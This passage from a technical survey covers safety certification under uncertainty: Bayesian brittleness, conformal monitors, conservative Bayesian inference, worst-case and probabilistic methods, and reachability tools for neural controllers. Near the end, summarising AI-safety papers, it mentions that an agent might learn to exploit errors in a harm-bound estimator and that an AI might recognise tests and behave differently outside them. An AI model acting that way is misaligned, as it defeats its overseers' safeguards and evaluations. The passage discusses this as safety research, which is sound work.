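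Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s², so its stopping distance from speed v is v²/16, but the analyst fits a straight line to stops from speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, measured with a noise level of 1 m. With plenty of data, the fitted line is close to 1.875v − 13.5. It is never off by more than about 1 m within the tested speeds, but at 30 m/s it predicts 42.7 m, while the car needs 56.3 m.

The 95% posterior interval for the distance at 30 m/s is about 2 m wide after 100 stops and 0.2 m wide after 10,000, but both intervals miss the true distance by more than 12 m. The fit raises the variance of the residuals by only 22%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in 100 stops but obvious in 10,000. If the analyst estimates the noise level from the same data, that increase can no longer be detected, and only a plot of the residuals against speed would show the curve.

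The remedy is a richer model, such as one with a v² term or a Gaussian process. But at 30 m/s, a Gaussian process's prediction depends more on the choice of kernel than on the data. Test stops at 30 m/s would settle the question more directly.

### Brittleness

A model that is almost right can also give a badly wrong posterior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that fixing any finite number of a prior's features, such as its averages, may leave the posterior almost completely undetermined. If the data are precise enough, some priors with those features put the posterior estimate near the bottom of the possible range and others put it near the top. They also showed that two models can assign nearly identical probabilities to events and yet lead to opposite conclusions.

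Suppose a model gives each of 20 finely recorded readings a probability of 1%, so the whole data set has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A rival model, under which the system is unsafe, gives each reading a probability of 10%, or 10⁻²⁰ for the whole set. If an analyst moves one millionth of the prior to the rival, the posterior favours the rival by 10¹⁴ to 1.

One objection is that the rival model has to fit these particular readings unusually well. Someone who had seen the data could build one, but an analyst who fixes the prior in advance is unlikely to include it by accident. The result therefore concerns the worst possible prior and doesn't show that ordinary errors have such large effects.

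Another objection is that brittleness depends on treating the readings as exact. A rival tailored to those readings has less advantage when the analyst records them more coarsely. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, account for this by conditioning on the event that the model produces data close to the observed data. The analyst has to choose how close, and a looser choice gives a wider posterior.

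The effect of a small error in the prior also depends on how the error is measured. If a prior's density is nowhere more than 10% too high or too low, the posterior odds of failure change by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so a stated risk of 1% could become about 1.2%. In the example with 20 readings, the prior changed by only a millionth in total, but the change gave weight to a model that had none before. The practical danger for a Bayesian certificate is a prior that rules out, or nearly rules out, a real way of failing.

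### Average coverage and dangerous cases

The standard conformal guarantee is only marginal, like the 95% in the wet-road example, so a method with 90% coverage overall can still fail most of the time near obstacles. The problem is worst when the important cases are rare. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to predict whether a system could soon reach an unsafe state, and a second classifier trained to reject predictions that were probably wrong. The ordinary networks were wrong in about 0.3% of cases, so a classifier that never rejected anything would have been right about 99.7% of the time and caught no errors. When the researchers applied conformal prediction to the rejection classifier, they calibrated it separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

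Ideally, the coverage would hold at every input x:

P( Y ∈ C(x) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α.

Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee, for every distribution, that its prediction region contains the outcome with a chosen probability at each input x. If x varies continuously and the outcome Y can be any number, a method with this guarantee must produce regions of infinite expected length at almost every x. A finite sample almost never contains the exact input x, so the outcomes in a tiny neighbourhood of x could be completely different from those nearby without the data showing it. Without an assumption such as a limit on how sharply outcomes change with x, the region has to allow for any value.

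In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, without naming the groups. A crude solution is ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage, since even if every miss fell in a group containing 5% of cases, only 10% of that group would be missed. They proved that no method can do much better than this without further assumptions.

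If the analyst names the groups in advance, calibrating separately in each one restores the guarantee for that group. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 calibration cases per group. If only one case in 1,000 belongs to the dangerous group, the analyst needs about 99,000 random cases to find that many. Sampling that group deliberately takes far fewer cases, but neither approach protects against a danger that nobody defined as a group.

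### New conditions

Reweighting can also correct for some changes in conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by how much more or less common its input has become. If wet roads rise from 10% of driving to 50%, each wet case counts five times and each dry case 0.56 times. In this example, 1,000 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. The weights must be known or well estimated, and the method fails if the new conditions never occurred in the calibration data. It also fails if the relation between input and outcome changes, for example because the brakes have worn.

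Neural networks' uncertainty estimates often fail to reflect changes in conditions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortions. Calibration got worse as the distortions increased, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee the same on distorted ones. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, were among the most reliable methods.

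Ensembles did much worse in a small regression test in *DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024). The networks were trained on noisy readings of a curve over two separate ranges of inputs, then tested inside and outside those ranges. The calibration error in the table is the typical gap between stated and observed coverage. Intervals that never contained the true value would have an error of about 0.58.

| Method | Error inside the training ranges | Error outside |
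|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Dropout (switches off random neurons) | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| SWAG (varies the weights around the end of training) | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Laplace approximation (Gaussian around the trained weights) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Anchored ensemble (ties each network to a random draw from the prior) | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| DEUP (a second network predicts the errors) | 0.07 | 0.24 |
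| DADEE (anchored ensemble plus error prediction) | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The ensemble scored poorly even inside the training ranges because its uncertainty in this test was only the disagreement between its networks. With plenty of data, the networks agreed closely on the curve while individual readings still scattered around it. A classifier's output probabilities can reflect such scatter, which may explain why ensembles did better in the image tests. DEUP learns the size of the scatter but has no errors to learn from outside the training ranges. DADEE, which adds the two kinds of uncertainty, did best here, though the test used only one curve and very small networks.

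Ataei and Dhiman also used these methods to steer a simulated robot around a couch. When the controller required each step to be safe with 90% probability, the failure rate near obstacles was 3.7% with dropout and 0.3% with DADEE, both well below the 10% allowed. The rate was 24% when the controller ignored uncertainty. But dropout's failure rate stayed near 4% as the required probability rose from 60% to 90%, so a designer could not rely on raising the requirement to reach 1%.

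### Policies that change their own data

In closed loop, a policy can cause a shift without any change in the outside world. Suppose a steering network makes an error in 1% of the states in its training data, and any error takes the car into unfamiliar states where the network keeps making errors. Over 100 steps, a constant 1% error rate would produce one error on average, but this network averages 37.

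Choosing between actions adds another bias. Suppose a predictor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe manoeuvres, and a planner in a dangerous situation checks 20 manoeuvres that are all unsafe. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that the predictor approves at least one, and the planner will then carry out an unsafe manoeuvre. The 5% error rate is correct for randomly chosen unsafe manoeuvres, but the planner chooses only from those the predictor approves.

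Calibration data collected under the new policy can fix both problems, as long as the policy then stays the same. If the engineer uses the results to change the policy, the states it visits change again, so each update needs either fresh data or a bound on how much the update can change the distribution.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, avoids assumptions about the data by correcting itself as it runs. After each case it updates its working error rate:

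α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss),

where α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the last region failed to contain the truth and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next region wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the share of misses cannot exceed 19.1% over 1,000 cases or 10.9% over 10,000, whatever the policy or the environment does.

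This guarantee is an average over time, so misses can cluster in dangerous moments. The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction, and it becomes more conservative only after a miss. Adjusting after a miss is acceptable if the miss is a slightly wrong forecast of another car's position, but not if it is a crash.

### Conformal and Bayesian monitors compared

Bortolussi and colleagues compared conformal and Bayesian uncertainty directly on six simulated systems, including an artificial pancreas, a cruise controller and a helicopter with 29 state variables. The conformal version used an ordinary network and measured how well each new prediction fitted the calibration data. The Bayesian versions used networks with uncertain weights, fitted either by variational inference or by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method. Each monitor rejected predictions that looked unreliable.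 The averages over the six systems were as follows:

| | Conformal | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Errors that the monitor rejected | 99.5% | 86.2% | 95.9% |
| All predictions rejected | 4.7% | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| Errors accepted per 10,000 states | 0.3 | 14 | 8 |

The paper's text gives Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's two rejection rates as 95.27% and 9.87%, but these do not match the averages above, which come from the paper's results for the individual systems. The conformal monitor performs better with either set of figures.

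The comparison is a less clear test of the two kinds of uncertainty. The networks differed, and the Bayesian ones made more errors to begin with. A trained classifier made the final decision to reject in both versions, so the conformal monitor's 99.5% is a measured result, not a conformal guarantee. The test states also came from the same distribution as the training states. Bortolussi and colleagues expect Bayesian methods to do better with noise and incomplete observations, but they did not test this.

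The Bayesian monitors were also harder to maintain. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo version for a water-tank system caught 96.8% of errors at first, but only 52.6% after the experimenters retrained it on more data without retuning it. Retuning brought the share back to 96.5%. An engineer who updated such a monitor in the field would need labelled test cases to notice the drop.

### Warnings at run time

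A low collision probability doesn't reveal false confidence, because a safe encounter would also give a low value. But the analyst can calculate in advance the highest probability that any estimate could produce. If even an estimated direct hit would stay below the alarm threshold, the monitor can report that the data are too poor to judge whether the encounter is safe.

A model's errors can be detected only where the system observes outcomes. The straight-line model of stopping distance would pass every check at city speeds, and its first visible error on a motorway would be a stop 13 m too long. A monitor can detect that 30 m/s is outside the tested range before the outcome is known, but such a range is much harder to define for camera images than for speed.

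Poor coverage in a rare group takes a long time to detect, and an overall count of misses may never reveal it. If the group makes up one case in 1,000, even a monitor that counts it separately will have only about ten examples from it after 10,000 cases overall. If six of those ten are misses, a 90% guarantee clearly does not hold for the group, but by then the system has failed six times in the situations that matter most.

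A general rise in the failure rate is easier to detect. Suppose the certified rate is 1% and the true rate increases to 5%. A sequential test that compares these two rates, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm, needs about 170 cases on average to detect the change, including about eight failures. The test is useful for errors that do no immediate harm, such as a wrong forecast or a near miss, provided these errors become more common before crashes do.

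## Methods that combine worst-case and probabilistic uncertainty

Many certification methods take the worst case over unknowns that are better described by bounds and average over those better described by probabilities. A motor, for example, has a maximum force. A gust of wind has no clear upper limit, but engineers may have plenty of data on how often strong gusts occur. The meaning of "safe with probability 99%" therefore depends on which unknowns the analyst averaged over.

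### A likely set, then safety for everything in it

In one common method, the analyst uses data to compute a set that contains the unknown θ with probability at least 1 − δ, then proves that the system is safe for every θ in that set. The certificate can be wrong only if θ lies outside the set, which happens with probability at most δ. The ellipse rule for satellite collisions works this way.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to drones that learn to fly by trial and error. Ordinary physics predicts most of a drone's motion, and an unknown function d(x) stands for the remaining acceleration at state x. A Gaussian process fitted to flight data gives an interval at each state that contains d(x) with probability p, such as 95%.

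The computer then uses Hamilton–Jacobi analysis to solve a game between two players. One steers and tries to keep the drone between the floor and the ceiling. The other picks the disturbance at every instant, anywhere within the interval, and tries to cause a crash. The solution gives V(x), the largest safety margin the steering player can guarantee from state x whatever the other player does, and the action that secures it. The learning algorithm can do anything while V is positive, but when V falls to zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the action given by the solution.

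The safe action keeps V from falling with probability at least p at any one state in the safe region, but a drone crosses many states. Fisac and colleagues therefore propose computing the probability that the intervals are right everywhere on at least one surface of constant V between the drone and the danger, since the drone would have to cross that surface to crash. Numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments instead used a local check that hands control to the safety controller when new data cast doubt on the interval at the current state.

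In one flight, a drone began with an untrained controller and dropped towards the floor. The safety controller stopped the fall, and within about a minute the drone was roughly following its target. In another flight, the Gaussian process had only ten seconds of data and produced a safe region that was too large. The local check kept the drone away from the floor until more data corrected the region. When the experimenters switched on a fan near the floor, a drone without the check hit the ground repeatedly, while one with the check stayed clear of it.

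These are good results for a system with two state variables, height and vertical speed. However, the local check does not guarantee safety over a whole flight. The safety controller's action also comes from the same model that the check has just cast doubt on. That did no harm here, because the safe response was to climb and the fan's effect weakened with height.

### Sharing δ over time steps

Suppose each of N steps brings a new random disturbance, and the probability that at least one disturbance leaves its interval must be at most δ. This probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, so it is enough to limit each step's probability to δ/N, even if the disturbances are dependent. For Gaussian disturbances and δ = 5%, each interval must then extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean for one step, 3.5 for 100 steps and 4.6 for 10,000. If the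 run has no fixed end, the limit for step t can be 6δ/(π²t²), because these limits add up to δ over all steps. The interval at step 1,000 then extends 5.5 standard deviations either side of the mean.

Wider intervals make a worst-case controller more conservative, but ignoring cancellation between disturbances has a larger effect. If 100 independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 add up, the controller must allow for all of them to reach 3.48 in the same direction, a total of 348. The actual total stays within 19.6 of zero with 95% probability because independent disturbances mostly cancel.

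If an unknown, such as the strength of a brake, never changes, one set covers the whole run and the analyst does not have to divide δ. An analyst who re-estimates the set as data arrive must divide δ among the estimates, unless the bound holds for all sample sizes at once, like the one used to set β for Gaussian processes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, avoid sharing by calibrating whole trajectories. They fit a linear model to recorded trajectories and use it to predict every state of each calibration trajectory from its starting state and inputs. They divide each prediction error by the typical error at that step and use the largest result as the trajectory's only score. Training-conditional conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold. The reachable set at each step contains every state the model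 can reach from any allowed starting state with any allowed inputs, widened by the threshold times the typical error at that step.

The method thus considers the worst case over starting states and inputs but treats noise probabilistically. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, a new trajectory from the same distribution stays inside the sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α. If α and δ are both 5%, this guarantee requires at least 59 calibration trajectories, regardless of the number of steps. Calibrating each step separately, dividing α and δ equally among the steps, would require 459 trajectories for five steps and 6,905 for 50.

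In simulations of a linear system with five state variables, Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 100 trajectories each. The share of new trajectories within the threshold fell below 95% in 3.7% of repetitions for five steps and in 3.5% for 50 steps, both within the allowed 5%. When they instead calibrated the error of a single step and added one such error per step, the final set had 11 times as much volume.

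They also compared their sets with those of a worst-case method that knew the true noise bound. When the five noise components were always equal, the worst-case sets had 2.6 times the volume on average. When the components were independent, the worst-case sets had 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width in each direction. The comparison is uneven because the worst-case sets had to contain every possible trajectory and the others only 95%. But the larger gap arises mainly because uncertainty about the model multiplies the worst-case set at every step.

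A new controller directly changes which states the system visits, but it changes the prediction errors only through flaws in the fitted model. In the hardest test, trajectories started at a corner of the allowed region and used a constant extreme input. The new method's sets still contained practically all of them, while two methods that calibrated the states directly covered 66.7% and 11.3%. The theorem covers a new controller only if the analyst widens the sets by an amount that depends on the model's error. Huang and colleagues leave bounding that error from data to future work.

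Their extension to noisy sensors does divide a 1% failure probability equally among the readings. More steps therefore require a larger assumed limit on the noise in each reading, and the size of the increase depends on the tails of the noise. Going from five steps to 50 would raise the limit by about 15% for Gaussian noise, but by about 56% for the heavy-tailed noise they also tested.

### Sets of probability distributions

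An analyst who trusts no single distribution can use a set of them, called a credal set. Each distribution in the set gives a failure probability. The analyst reports the lowest and highest of these probabilities, and the certificate is valid if the true distribution is in the set.

Suppose a car's deceleration varies from stop to stop with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The car needs 6.67 m/s² to stop in time, and the analyst knows only that the mean is between 7.0 and 7.3 m/s². The failure probability is therefore between 0.08%, at the upper mean, and 4.8%, at the lower one. Treating every mean in the range as equally likely would give a single figure of 1.3%, which hides the possibility that this car fails almost four times as often.

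A probability box describes such a set by two curves, a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the deceleration is below each value. Boxes are easy to store and combine, but a box also includes distributions of other shapes that fit between its curves, and some of these may be distributions that could not occur.

Distributionally robust methods often start from a reference distribution and consider every distribution within a chosen distance of it. If the probability of any event on future roads differs by at most one percentage point from its probability in the tests, a failure bound of 0.3% becomes 1.3%. The test data cannot determine that distance, because it depends on roads that the car has not yet driven. Other methods fix only the mean and variance. If deceleration has a mean of 7.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it falls below 6.67 in 0.8% of stops under a Gaussian distribution,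 but can do so in nearly 15% under another distribution with the same mean and variance.

An interval Markov decision process applies the idea to a system that moves randomly between states, with a range for each transition probability. Suppose a robot near an obstacle gets clear at each step with probability 90–98%, crashes with probability 1–3%, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability that it crashes before getting clear is then between 1.0% and 3.2%. For larger models, an algorithm works backwards from the end, at each step giving the most dangerous next state as much probability as the ranges allow.

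If the ranges are confidence intervals from data, the analyst must divide the error probability δ among them, and a model with 1,000 states may have several thousand intervals. The usual algorithm also picks the worst probabilities separately in each state. If one unknown, such as the grip of the tyres, affects every state, the algorithm may assume a slippery road in one state and a dry road in the next, which makes the bound too pessimistic.

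### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference uses a set of priors instead of a single one. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for assessors who can justify a few statements about a system but not a complete prior. The method searches all priors that agree with those statements and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use it for self-driving cars. The assessor is θ = 90% confident that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. The claim to support is only that the car is at least as safe as those drivers, so that its rate is at most b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

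θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

The worst prior puts 90% of its weight exactly at ε, the least favourable value that still meets the goal, and the other 10% just above b, where a car is unsafe but as hard as possible to tell from a safe one. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, a factor of 2.11, which takes 69 million miles. A classical test, which uses no prior, takes 275 million miles, and an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million.

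Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the initial 90%. If the evidence justified starting at only 50%, the same 69 million miles would give 68% confidence. Under the stated beliefs, no number of clean miles can support a rate lower than ε.

A single fatality changes the worst prior. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵. After a fatality, the worst prior puts 90% of its probability at that limit, where a fatality is almost impossible, so the fatality becomes strong evidence that the car is not that safe. For a claimed rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, one fatality raises the required mileage from about 190 million miles to 3.9 billion. If the limit were zero, no number of miles without a fatality would restore any confidence in the claim.

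Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that more detailed data can reduce the confidence an assessor can guarantee. Their example is a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor knows only that one failure occurred, further failure-free operation can restore confidence. If the assessor knows that the failure was a false alarm, but has a lower limit only on the total failure rate, the guaranteed confidence drops permanently to zero, because under the worst-case prior good monitors never raise false alarms. Setting a separate lower limit on the rate of each kind of failure solves the problem.

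Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse data can make claims dangerously optimistic even when the assessor uses the data conservatively. An estimate that stays at zero isn't sensible either, because few assessors would defend the prior that produces it. A permanent zero means that the stated beliefs were too weak to support any conclusion.

The method is conservative only about the prior, and its usual form still assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some probability that failures come in clusters. Failure-free tests then raise confidence at first but eventually lower it, because a system that fails in long bursts could pass every test if no burst had begun. If the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, confidence does not decline, but it is still limited. With 70% confidence in perfection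 and 10% in clustering, the guaranteed confidence never exceeds 87.5%.

Evidence from one setting can also support a claim about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90% confident that a new setting is no worse than the old one. After 200 clean runs in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. The gain levels off as more old runs are added, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether the settings are comparable.

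### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar precaution for an AI system that is about to act. Many hypotheses about the world may fit the data, and each gives a probability that the action causes harm. Averaging these probabilities can hide a correct hypothesis that most of the others contradict. The proposal is to block the action if the highest harm probability among the plausible hypotheses exceeds a limit.

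They prove two main results, both of which assume that the list of hypotheses is finite or countable and that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero. One result covers independent data from a single distribution. They choose the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. After enough observations, the probability of harm under this hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so an engineer cannot tell when the guarantee begins.

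The other result holds from the start and allows data that depend on earlier actions. Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability, and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the highest one among the hypotheses kept. The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true hypothesis rarely count heavily against it. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. This covers all times at once, so there is no need to share δ over steps.

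Choosing α is difficult without knowing the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues' experiment has 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so δ = 5% requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.005% can then block an action. In a realistic problem, the true hypothesis could have a far smaller prior probability. If the prior probability halves with every bit needed to describe a hypothesis, a 1,000-bit hypothesis has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

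In the experiment, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and tried to earn high rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With α near zero, where the theorem's guarantee is strongest, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the hypotheses, and sometimes worse.

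The limit also applies to each action separately. As Bengio and colleagues note, if each of 25 actions has a 10% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 93%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

They list six open problems. The bound may be far too cautious. Computing the posterior is hard, and so is searching for the most cautious hypothesis at run time. A complete hypothesis about the world may be too large to use. Someone must also translate a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent might learn to exploit them.

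### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound contributes to a larger programme that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. They want a world model to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which can be assigned probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which cannot. A guarantee may rest on a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models. It may be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power grows. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate every future effect that matters for safety. The definition therefore favours worst-case modelling where possible but does not specify which unknowns to model this way.

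Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently outside it. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports using models, but engineers can measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, whereas harm and causation, as the paper acknowledges, are hard to define formally.

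Bengio is an author of both papers, and the later one calls it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme. It offers a method for the verifier, one of the three components, and assumes that the definition of harm and data about it are available. The result is a theorem and a small experiment, which is still far from a safeguard for a powerful AI system.

### Whether the combinations get the best of both

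The methods make different trades between bounds and probabilities:

| Method | Worst case over | Averaged over | What the certificate asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process and Hamilton–Jacobi analysis | Disturbances within the estimated intervals | Functions in the posterior | At a given state, the safe action preserves the margin with probability at least p |
| Conformal reachability | Starting states and inputs | Noise and calibration data | With confidence 1 − δ, a new trajectory stays in the sets with probability at least 1 − α |
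| Credal sets and interval Markov decision processes | Distributions in the set | Outcomes under each distribution | The failure probability is at most the highest in the set |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Priors that fit the stated beliefs | Failure rates under each prior | Confidence in the claimed rate is at least the reported figure |
| Cautious harm bound | Plausible hypotheses | Outcomes and data | With probability 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the bound |

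Some of these combinations need weaker assumptions than the methods they replace. Conservative Bayesian inference is valid for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, so the assessor has to specify less than in an ordinary Bayesian analysis. Conformal reachability assumes independent trajectories instead of a hard bound on the noise. The ellipse rule for satellites avoids false confidence, because poor tracking makes the ellipse larger and an alarm more likely.

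Fisac and colleagues' framework comes closer to inheriting both sets of assumptions. The intervals require a suitable kernel and noise model, and the game requires a correct physical model of everything outside d(x). An analyst who is 95% sure of each set can be only 90% sure of both, unless the two are known to be related.

Worst-case reasoning within a set also gives no protection if the truth lies outside it. In the braking example, the ten readings and the Gaussian noise model give an interval from 6.76 to 7.54 m/s² for δ = 10⁻⁶. A car that brakes at 6.76 m/s² stops in 29.6 m, so the two-step method certifies it. But with the sensor that reads 0.5 too high, the car hits the obstacle, as it did under the purely Bayesian certificate.

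Combining the two kinds of uncertainty can also be much more conservative than calculating the probability directly. A controller that is safe throughout the 95% region for 1,000 parameters needs a margin of 32.8 standard deviations, even if safety depends on only one combination of those parameters. If the analyst knows in advance which combination matters, a margin of 1.6 standard deviations is enough for the same 95%.

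## Certifying neural policies in closed loop

A verifier can prove a property of an image classifier by bounding its output once. A neural policy that flies a quadrotor, however, acts ten times a second, and each action changes the policy's next input. A certificate has to cover the whole sequence of actions and the physics between them, so even very small policies can be hard to certify.

### Following every state forward

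Closed-loop reachability starts from a set X₀ of possible starting states. For each control period k, it repeats three steps:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set X_k. This gives a set of actions that includes every action the policy could choose.
2. Advance a model of the physics to get a set X_{k+1} that contains every state the system could be in at the end of the period, and check that nothing unsafe can happen on the way.
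3. Start again from X_{k+1}.

If every set passes the check, no run from X₀ fails before the last step, provided the model of the physics is right.

The sets can grow even when the real system is stable. Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x + u, and the policy chooses u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analyst who records only these two intervals must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, even though the policy chooses u = −0.5 when x = 1. The resulting interval for the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the interval is about [−58, 58], while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

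Linear bounds on the network prevent this because they record how the action depends on the state. If the action is −0.5x give or take 0.05, the next state is 0.5x give or take 0.05. Each step adds a new error but halves the old ones, so the bound settles at ±0.1. If the system didn't shrink old errors, the errors from 50 steps would add up to ±2.5, and the wrapping effect could widen the bound further.

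### The 2026 ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that analyse physical systems controlled by software. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and they send at most six control values to the physical system. By comparison, the competition for tools that analyse networks without a physical system included a network with 138 million parameters.

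CROWN-Reach uses CROWN's linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the physics. JuliaReach uses zonotopes and Taylor models. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of shared variables, so the sets can be curved. The table gives the time each tool took to prove that the policy meets its specification. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
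|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Navigation, policy trained on sets | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | 20 | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Undecided | – | Undecided |
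| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Smaller start only | Undecided | – |

The quadrotor has to climb to a height of about 1 and stay there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere within ±0.4. CROWN-Reach had to split this starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers cut the range to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. On the double pendulum, however, CORA was the tool that failed, so no tool is best on every problem.

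The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. A cart-pole has only four, but its policy acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA verified the policy only for a starting set shrunk to 40% in each dimension, or 2.6% of the volume.

Spacecraft docking also has four state variables, and nobody has solved it for the full starting set. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form, but the starting set probably adds to it. At the nearest and fastest corner of that set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a speed bound that is 2% too high exceeds the limit. Halving the range of starting velocities raises the margin at that corner from 0.007 to about 0.2 m/s, and JuliaReach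 found a proof for this smaller set in seven seconds.

For the navigation task, where a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, the developers trained one policy in the usual way, on individual states, and another on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained policy about 180 times faster. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so network size does not explain the difference.

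Three tools found that the policy in the aeroplane benchmark, a network with 12 inputs and 6 outputs, violates the specification. One failing run is enough to show this, so the result is little evidence about whether tools can prove that a network of that size meets its specification.

Some results depend on assumptions about what happens outside the network. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the policy advises a pilot, who can follow the advice more or less sharply. The specification covers every choice the pilot could make, but CORA and CROWN-Reach each used a fixed rule for the pilot. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 ft/s, both tools verified the policy for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation for one who picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

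The fourth tool, immrax, models the policy as updating its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. With continuous updates, it found that the single-pendulum policy fails, although the other three tools proved that the same network succeeds with 20 updates a second. A certificate for one update rate can therefore be invalid at a faster one. For a benchmark on controlling a rigid body's orientation, immrax's results table lists a failure, but the accompanying text describes the policy as verified.

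The four tools verified and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Proving a single step

A Lyapunov function makes it unnecessary to follow the system through time. It is a function V of the state, similar to energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, turn this idea into a question for a network verifier. Let g(x) be the state one step after x under the policy. The analyst chooses a box B around the target, a level ρ and a rate κ, and asks the verifier to prove that every x in B satisfies

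V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

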